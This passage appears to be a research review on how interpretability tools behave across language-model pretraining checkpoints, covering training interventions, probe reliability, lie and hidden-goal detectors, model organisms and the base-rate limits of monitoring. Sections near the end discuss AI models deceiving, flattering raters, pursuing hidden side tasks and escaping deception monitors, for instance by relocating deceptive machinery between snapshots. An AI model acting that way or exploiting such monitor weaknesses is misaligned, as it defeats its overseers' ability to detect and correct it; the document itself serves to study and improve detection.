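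Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a baseline from probes fitted on a run with different starting weights, since separate runs need not share any directions. The PolyPythia models, which repeat Pythia 160M with other starting weights or data orders, make this possible. The second is another matrix, in which every tool is applied through a linear map between checkpoints fitted on unlabelled text, to test the inference about linking checkpoints. If these maps raised scores that were low in the first matrix, and a map from the untrained network did not, then the early checkpoints already contained the information and only its direction had changed.

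## Experiments that alter training

A transfer matrix comes from observation alone, so even a full one could not show that one structure in a model caused another. Suppose some attention heads begin to follow grammatical links at step 20,000, and the model's grammatical judgements improve at step 25,000. The heads may have made the improvement possible, or a third change may have caused both. Extra checkpoints would date the two events more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

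To test whether the model needed the heads in order to learn, a researcher has to interfere with them while the model is still training. Ablating them at step 25,000 wouldn't settle the question.

### How a forked run works

A forked run makes this test by starting several continuations from one checkpoint:

1. Load a checkpoint from before the change of interest, together with the optimiser's stored state.
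2. Continue one copy exactly as in the original run. Continue another with one factor changed, such as the data, the learning rate or an added term in the loss.
3. Measure the structure and the behaviour in both copies at the same later steps.

The copies are identical up to the fork, so later differences come from the changed factor or from chance. Repeating the comparison with several data orders shows how much the difference varies by chance. For example, if the altered copy scores 0.06, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.09 lower on grammar in four pairs, the average difference is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.009. Comparing four altered runs with four unrelated unaltered runs would give a standard error of 0.021 if scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03.

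Forking a training run can test only what happens after the fork. The experiment that trained three copies of OLMo 2 1B on different texts was a small fork from step 1,000. Olsson and colleagues instead changed the attention keys from the start of training, which made induction heads form earlier. Most of the experiments below also alter whole runs and compare them with separate, unaltered ones.

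### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed intervention on a language model's internal structure. They trained BERT models and studied attention heads that attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. For each type of grammatical link, they picked the head whose strongest attention most often fell on the correct word. They then calculated how often these heads together identified the word that each word depends on.

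In ordinary runs, the attention score jumped at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, during a steep fall in the loss. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, began to rise sharply just afterwards. But across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with a higher attention score were no better at grammar. This is weak evidence against a causal link, since all 25 were trained normally and may have differed too little to reveal one.

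To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L(prediction) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of words that an automatic parser marked as grammatically linked. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. With λ = 0.001, the value used for temporary suppression, a passage with 400 pairs and an average γ of 0.9 would add 0.36 to the loss, a considerable penalty when the prediction loss is below 2.

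The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for grammar. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
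| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

Suppression removed the sudden jump in the attention score and lowered grammatical accuracy. When Chen and colleagues shifted the jump to other points in training, grammatical accuracy still rose after it. These results are much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events in a single ordinary run.

The paper's conclusion that this attention structure is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. At step 100,000, models trained with the structure suppressed still scored 17 percentage points above chance on grammar, compared with 24 for ordinary models. The differences at both steps are a little under two standard errors. Promoting the structure made the models much worse at predicting words and did not clearly improve their grammar, so more of this attention is not enough to improve grammar.

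The penalty also reduced attention to nearby words in general, not only to grammatically linked words, which are often close together. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure may be responsible for the effect. A useful control would penalise attention to words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. When it ended after 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than in ordinary runs. When it lasted well beyond step 6,000, where the suppressed models' loss fell sharply, the jump in attention never occurred. Ending suppression during that fall produced the worst models. A fork at one step may therefore produce a different result from a fork a few thousand steps later.

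Suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps lowered the loss at step 100,000 by only 0.02, and this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. The 0.02 figure is probably inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the duration that gave the lowest loss at step 100,000.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Two older studies of image classifiers show how a structure can matter early in training and much less later. Many neurons in such networks respond mainly to one class of image, which makes them attractive to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn them. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

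SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5.

They then added −α times the network's average selectivity to the loss, so that a negative α discourages selective neurons. In ResNet18, a network trained to classify small images, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In a smaller network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, while encouraging selectivity made the networks worse.

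The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons without reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those too.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective neurons at all. They tracked a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes over the ImageNet photographs. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, fell over the next few and then levelled off. Ablating the most selective neurons did more harm in early epochs than in later ones, but even in early epochs, ablating random neurons in these layers did more harm still.

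Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty (α = −20) from different epochs until the end of training. Networks penalised from the beginning ended up clearly less accurate. Those penalised from epoch 1 or later did almost as well as unpenalised networks, so the penalty did much damage only during the first epoch. The team describes the selective neurons in finished networks as vestiges of that period.

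The size of the penalty complicates this conclusion. A network guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If average selectivity were 0.3, the penalty would add 6, so it could compete with the classification loss in the first epoch. With a weaker penalty (α = −1), starting at the beginning made little difference. Penalizing an unrelated property with the same strength would show how much harm comes from disrupting early training in general.

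When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered from the damage over more than 20 further epochs. Early selectivity seems to help a network learn, but a network can learn without it if the penalty is later removed. Both papers limit their findings to image classifiers, so they are a precedent for language models rather than evidence about them.

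### How much runs differ by chance

To show an effect, an intervention has to produce a larger difference than a new random seed would. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation between seeds in 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In these runs, the seed sets both the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled and packed into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

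On average, refitted probes for seven linguistic properties began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves were similar at every model size. Benchmark accuracy was also similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs.

Individual answers varied much more. van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement c expected by chance:

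κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds settled near 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement c is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5 per cent of questions, so even runs with the same accuracy would give different answers to more than a third. An altered run could therefore disagree with an unaltered one at that rate even if the intervention had no effect.

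Agreement between runs was higher at step 1,000, with a κ of about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all defaulting to the same wrong answers, so early agreement is poor evidence of shared knowledge.

The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. To see what set them apart, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the unstable runs entered the third state early, skipped the fourth and later returned to earlier states.

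These departures began long before accuracy dropped, which suggests they could serve as a useful warning. The number of checkpoints in each state predicted the final accuracy of the ten runs with an R² of 0.99, but the prediction was reliable only when it used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. It also depends mainly on one run. The reported value is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight seeds.

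The probe results are averages over seeds, so they don't show whether the two unstable runs represented grammar differently. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats details specific to one run as noise, but a safety team monitoring a single run may need those details.

### Filtering the training text

Researchers can also change the training text. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which the text's syntactic complexity determined whether models learned hierarchical grammatical rules or surface shortcuts.

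*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered training data to keep unwanted knowledge out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. It aimed to give open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, safeguards that would be hard to undo. If a model is never trained on the text that teaches a subject, the corpus explains why it lacks that knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about the subject, however, may still hold the information, and a probe may be able to find it.

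Probes could be tested on two models that differ only in whether texts containing certain knowledge were filtered out of the training data. A probe for that knowledge should succeed on the unfiltered model and fail on the filtered one at every checkpoint. If it succeeds on both, it is probably detecting something simpler, such as technical vocabulary that also occurs in harmless texts. But the filter could also have missed some of the knowledge, or the model could have inferred it from related material, so the researcher would need to test the filtered model's answers as well. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen text, would show the effects of using a smaller corpus.

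### What annealing changes

The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, also changes during most training runs. Developers often anneal a model at the end of training, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has usually not been annealed.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), annealing had a large effect on interpretability scores. The models have an extra module between the last hidden state and the readout, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum of 33,732 possible labelled concepts, 101,196 unlabelled ones and a remainder. One score, the independence loss, measures how much information the labelled and unlabelled parts share, and lower is better. After annealing, it fell to between a third and a tenth of its previous value.

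The learning rate cannot take all the credit, because Madsen and colleagues changed other settings in the same phase.

| Setting | Before annealing | During annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Constant | Falls steadily to zero |
| Chance of using the correct labelled concepts instead of the model's predictions | 0.5 | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Chance of using a reference vector for the unlabelled part instead of the model's prediction | 0.5 | 1 |
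| Labelled concepts kept per token | 16 | 32 |
| Unlabelled concepts kept per token | No limit applied | 128 |

The last two changes could affect the score without any training, because the independence loss is calculated from the vectors that these limits alter. Applying the new limits to a checkpoint from before annealing and measuring the score again would quickly test this. The models also see more text during annealing, which may improve the score by itself.

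To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the other settings, a researcher could continue training four copies of the same checkpoint. One would have no changes, one only a lower learning rate, one only the other settings changed, and one both changes. Suppose the independence loss ends at 8, 4, 2 and 1, respectively. Lowering the learning rate then halves the loss whether or not the other settings change. If the last figure were 2 instead of 1, lowering the learning rate would have no effect once the other settings had changed.

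There is still good reason to expect the learning rate to matter. Consider a single weight u with loss u²/2, which training adjusts using a gradient with random noise of standard deviation 1:

u ← u − η(u + noise)

At a constant learning rate η, the weight keeps fluctuating around its best value, zero, with variance η/(2 − η). The standard deviation is 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. A checkpoint saved at a high learning rate therefore contains more random displacement, and two successive checkpoints can differ even if the model is learning nothing new.

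Consistent with this, van der Wal and colleagues found that the rotation of probe subspaces between checkpoints of the Pythia models roughly follows the learning rate. The rotation peaks around step 2,000, when the learning rate reaches its maximum, and falls to about 20 degrees by the end of training. Some of the apparent settling of representations late in pretraining may therefore come from smaller weight adjustments. The learning rate falls as training proceeds, so the Pythia checkpoints alone can't show how much of the settling has this cause. Chen and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the sudden jump they found in syntactic attention, but the jump remained when they plotted it against the distance the weights had moved instead of the step number.

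Comparing a mid-run checkpoint with a finished model therefore mixes the effect of more training text with the effect of annealing. Madsen and colleagues avoided this in their scaling study by annealing a separate branch from each checkpoint. They had tried to estimate the prediction loss after annealing without running the branches, but the estimates were inconsistent across model families and sizes, and interpretability scores may be no easier to correct for annealing.

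Annealing a separate branch from each checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In this schedule, annealing makes up the last 20 per cent of a run, so each branch takes a quarter as much compute as the training before it. Annealing ten evenly spaced checkpoints would add about 1.4 times the compute of the original run.

A team that wants to know what a model represents at step 50,000 should examine that checkpoint as it is. The annealed branch is worth running and examining if the team wants to know what the model would be like had training finished there. A detector calibrated on the checkpoint may need a new threshold for the branch, and vice versa.

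## Detecting deception and other unwanted properties before training ends

A detector can work during pretraining only if the checkpoint already has the property being detected. The labels used to fit and test the detector must also be correct for that checkpoint, and the alarm threshold must suit that checkpoint's scores.

An experiment with simple facts illustrates the first two requirements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tested Pythia 6.9B at 15 checkpoints on short sequences of factual statements. At each checkpoint, it measured how often the model completed the last fact correctly and how well a linear probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false.

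| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

At step 1,000, the model has learned almost none of these facts. If it writes that the capital of France is Rome, the statement is a mistake rather than a lie. Any lie detector, however good, would score near chance if tested at this step with labels from the finished model.

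### Characters who lie and models that deceive

Deception is harder to label than factual truth because a base model predicts the words of many speakers, including honest witnesses, fraudsters and fictional villains. Its predictions improve if its activations encode how reliable each speaker is.

The truth-encoding study explains why. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore lower its loss by expecting another. In a simplified world where a share ρ of texts is entirely true and the rest give random answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model up to

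H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the next fact. That is 1 bit if half the texts are false, but only 0.08 bits if 1 per cent are. Small transformers trained on such texts memorised the facts first and encoded truth later, and the delay was longer when falsehoods were rarer. Llama 3 8B behaved as this account predicts. After two false sentences instead of two true ones, it gave the correct completion 4.55 times less probability.

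Pretraining rewards a base model for encoding "this character is lying" because doing so helps it predict the character. A probe that finds this signal has therefore learned something about the text, not that the model is deceptive. To deceive, the model itself would have to assert something it takes to be false. A base model continues a conspiracy theorist's blog as readily as a climate scientist's, so the claims it writes need not be its own assertions.

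*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines lying in chat models relative to what the finished assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition can't be used during pretraining, because there is no assistant yet.

Even with that definition, existing detectors are unreliable. Von Klinski and colleagues had three chat models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then applied eight probes from earlier work. Many failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both followed the same description of the character. To find out what the probes had learned instead, the team built tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

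- **Likelihood.** Worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows this instruction and the right one, "(13)", does not.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with instructions. Relying on likelihood is the most worrying of these shortcuts for a base model, because pretraining consists of learning how probable each continuation is.

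### Labels that carry over to other checkpoints

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking only for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes a fact: the earlier text establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model needed to learn it to do well in training.

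A knowing falsehood is contextual if it contradicts a fact established in the preceding text. For example, a tool reports that a program failed its tests, and the assistant tells the user that it passed. Anyone can label this from the transcript, so the label is the same for every model. Other knowing falsehoods are introspective. When a model denies having a hidden goal, the same words can be honest from one model and a lie from another.

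Contextual labels should therefore carry over between checkpoints if the model can follow the text, but introspective labels have to be rebuilt because the model's beliefs change as it learns. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat falsehoods about well-known facts as almost independent of the model, which is reasonable for the competent models they study but not for Pythia at step 1,000.

Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts labelled from context reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting the steps in which an AI agent pursued a hidden side task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes also generalised to introspective cases. When two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for only one of them, a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

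This suggests that a detector trained on reusable labels can catch lies that the transcript alone does not reveal, which is encouraging for checkpoint studies. But the method requires a model that can answer questions about itself. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". An early base model may treat the question as more dialogue to continue.

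### Five kinds of trustworthiness in Amber

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the main early study of safety-related properties during pretraining, probed 360 checkpoints of LLM360's Amber for five properties. It labelled the texts, so it did not have to determine what the model itself believed.

| Dimension | Source of the texts | What the probe has to separate |
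|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | Questions with true answers and with false ones |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and harmless statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus texts by GPT-4 | Acceptable and unacceptable uses of personal information |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped and other statements |
| Robustness | SST-2 | Original sentences and copies with some letters switched between upper and lower case |

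They fitted 57,600 probes, one for each combination of property, checkpoint and layer, on the activation at the last token. For all five properties, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers. They found the same pattern in OLMo 7B. They don't report the training step at which any of the properties became detectable, so their results don't show the order in which they did.

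The published Amber checkpoints may also start too late to show the onsets. They are roughly 3 billion tokens apart, and the probe for morally loaded words in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* passed its threshold after 2.1 billion tokens.

All five labels describe the model's input rather than its behavior. The robustness probe, for instance, detects odd capital letters, which is weak evidence of whether typing errors would change the model's answers. Qian and colleagues also did not compare their probes with control tasks or an untrained network, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from individual words.

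### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer's activations depend on the labels and on the input, using the first layer's activations to represent the input. Both kinds of dependence rose during a short first phase, which they call fitting. During a much longer second phase, which they call compression, dependence on the input fell while dependence on the labels mostly kept rising. They suggest that the model first learns to represent its input in general and then discards irrelevant detail.

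The published checkpoints showed only the fall. Qian and colleagues suspected that these checkpoints missed an earlier rise, so they retrained the model from random weights on the text used for the first checkpoint, saving more copies along the way. The rise appeared in those copies, so the whole fitting phase probably happens within about the first 3 billion tokens.

The evidence for compression is weaker because mutual information, the quantity they wanted, is very hard to calculate for long vectors. They used a substitute based on the similarity of pairs of activations:

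k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

If σ is 100 and two activations are 100 apart, their similarity is 0.61. Doubling every activation lowers it to 0.14, although the activations carry the same information. Activation sizes change a lot during pretraining, so unless σ changes with them, part of the apparent compression could be a change of scale.

### Steering a later model with an earlier checkpoint

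The third experiment tested whether directions from pretraining still work after fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues used checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining, and subtracted its average activation on untruthful texts from its average on truthful ones. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations of AmberChat, a version of Amber fine-tuned for conversation, as it generated answers. They did the same with a vector computed from AmberChat's own activations.

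| Measure | AmberChat alone | With halfway vector | With its own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Toxic outputs | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Privacy questions correct | 50.6% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
| Stereotype questions correct | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy on altered sentences | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |

The vector from halfway through pretraining worked about as well as AmberChat's own, so a useful direction for truthfulness remained through the second half of pretraining and the fine-tuning. In OLMo, a vector from checkpoint 279 raised the share of truthful answers from 46.7 to 67.1 per cent. The comparison did not include a random vector of the same length, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, so it is less certain how much truthfulness rose than that it rose at all.

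Steering also changed properties other than the one each vector was named for. The truthfulness vector lowered scores on the tests of stereotypes and altered sentences. A fairness vector from the same checkpoint raised the stereotype score to 58.0 per cent but lowered a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37.3 to 28.5 per cent.

### From labelled texts to character traits

In later work, Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their persona vectors from text that the model itself wrote. Besides evil and humour, they traced impoliteness and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The sycophancy vector formed about as early in pretraining as the evil vector.

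The kinds of behaviour that served as examples of a trait changed during training. Sadism became more common early in training in the passages used to build the evil vector, while evasive responses to objectionable views became rarer in those used for sycophancy. A detector fitted on early examples of "evil" would therefore have learned from a somewhat different mix of behaviour than one fitted later.

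Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on such traits. They showed that the directions exist early, but they did not try changing pretraining to remove one. They also tested the directions by steering, which can work with a less accurate direction than is required for detection.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) measured detection directly, though again for harmful text, by testing its detector on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The average F1 score rose from 50 after 1 billion tokens to 72 after 42 billion and 80 in the finished base model. About three quarters of the improvement during pretraining came in roughly the first 1 per cent of the run. The instruction-tuned version scored 90, so testing only base checkpoints would have underestimated how well the method works on the released assistant.

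### Dearnaley's proposal

Dearnaley (2023) proposed in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* that a base model's skill at portraying liars could help to catch a deceptive assistant. The proposal assumes that models learn deceit by imitating people. Because pretraining gives feedback on every token, it should remove the extra machinery a model needs to pretend to have one behaviour while having another, unless the text rewards that machinery.

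Dearnaley sees more danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. If the raters slightly favour flattery, the model may earn more by flattering them while appearing honest. It would probably assemble that behaviour from the deceit it learned in pretraining, since inventing it afresh would be much harder. The proposal has three steps:

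1. Give the finished base model prompts that could lead to honest or deceitful text, and find the components that are active mainly in the deceitful continuations.
2. Save frequent snapshots during fine-tuning, and measure the activity of these components on a large set of questions.
3. Expect the activity to fall, except when the conversation is about lying or the user asks for a deceitful character. If it rises elsewhere, abandon the run, revise the training and start again from the base model.

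Dearnaley warns against editing the model to reduce activity linked to deceit, because this might only teach it forms of deceit that interpretability tools miss. To escape detection, a model would have to copy its machinery for deceit elsewhere and restore the original between two training snapshots. Dearnaley considers this close to impossible if the snapshots are frequent and unpredictable.

The proposal is to monitor fine-tuning, using pretraining only as a source of reference components. It would not work on pretraining checkpoints without changes, because the corpus contains many deceitful characters. The components should become more active as the model learns to write such characters, so a rise in their activity would not be a warning sign.

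### Objections to the proposal

Dearnaley expected the components to be in the layers that decide how to slant the facts, but could not find the source of that account when a commenter asked for it. Another commenter linked to evidence that lying happens just under a third of the way through the model's layers, earlier than Dearnaley had suggested. The exact location matters little, because the first step would find the components wherever they are.

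*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a more serious difficulty for deception detectors in general. "Deception" describes what an agent intends, while interpretability describes the algorithm a model runs, and nobody has worked out how the two relate. A model might mislead people using its ordinary machinery for planning and predicting their reactions, with no component that is active only when it deceives. A commenter on the post replied that tools can already catch some cases in which a model believes one thing and says another, which is useful even if they miss others.

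Another problem is that heads in Pythia lose functions that other heads take over, so falling activity in the reference components could mean that deceit has moved to other components. Repeating the first step at every snapshot would help, but unlike Dearnaley's fixed reference, it would rely on the cooperation of a model that might already be deceptive.

Restarting can also select for deception that the check misses. Suppose a flawed training method makes 95 of every 100 runs deceptive, and the check catches 90 per cent of these without flagging any honest runs. On average, 9.5 deceptive runs and 5 honest ones pass, so a run that passes has a 66 per cent chance of being deceptive. Revising the training method, as Dearnaley recommends, is therefore essential.

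### How the training method affects detection

Researchers rarely have a naturally deceptive model to test a detector on, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that success on one model organism is a poor guide to success on another.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh, integrated training, worked it into the data for an ordinary post-training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They adjusted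 the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

Detection still varied widely. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the input text was unrelated to the quirk, the oracle led an investigator to the right quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases on average, but in only 10.8 per cent for integrated training. The team also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of "teacher" models that already had a quirk. The average was 16.3 per cent for students whose teachers had acquired the quirk through training.

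No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to interpret. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Diluting the quirk's training data with an equal amount of unrelated text made the oracle less accurate in two of eight comparisons between OLMo models, more accurate in two, and made little difference in four.

Szablewski and colleagues did not train quirks into a model during pretraining. They expect such quirks would be harder to detect, because the relevant examples would be spread more thinly and more entangled with everything else the model learns. This is plausible, and the results for integrated training are consistent with it, but the mixed results for dilution are a reason to test it.

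The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A pretraining team always has an earlier checkpoint, but the two checkpoints also differ in everything else the model learned between them. A fair test would be to train one model on a pretraining corpus with sparsely scattered text that teaches a harmless quirk, train a second model without that text, and apply the tools to both at every checkpoint.

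In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues used model organisms to test the detection of hidden goals, so these findings also suggest that their AUROC of 0.995 may not hold for goals that a model acquires in another way.

### When true cases are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the property is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 texts written by a model are deceptive. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others finds 90 true cases and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right. This detector has an AUROC of 0.995 if the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes.

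Real detectors have similar error rates. The probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms on ordinary chat. The hidden-goal probe in *Telling FIBS* caught 94 per cent of lies with 3 per cent false alarms, using a threshold set on other data. The table applies these and other rates to the same 100,000 texts.

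| Cases caught | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 94% | 3% | 94 | 2,997 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 15% | 90 | 14,985 | 0.6% |

Catching more of the true cases barely raises the share of flags that are correct, but cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises it to almost half. The last row uses roughly the worst false-alarm rate that Shire and Kim measured after a model update.

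A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true cases and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many errors, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as a person's judgement of the text.

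Tracking the number of flags over training is no easier. The detector raises 89 more flags if the number of deceptive texts doubles from 100 to 200 between two checkpoints, but 100 more if its false-alarm rate drifts from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. A team therefore needs to remeasure the false-alarm rate at each checkpoint, using enough texts known to be honest to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points.

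### Monitoring in AI laboratories

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe current practice as monitoring AI agents as they use tools and act on instructions during reinforcement learning, testing or deployment. The leading methods analyze text, including the agent's actions and written reasoning. Some production systems also use probes on activations, which need far less computation than having a second language model read everything.

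None of this amounts to monitoring pretraining, when the model predicts existing text and takes no actions. A developer that says it used interpretability "during training" could mean on pretraining checkpoints, during reinforcement learning or in an audit of the nearly finished model. To support a claim about pretraining, the developer would have to name the checkpoints in its system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. For each checkpoint, it would have to state whether it refitted the detector and give the false-alarm rate.
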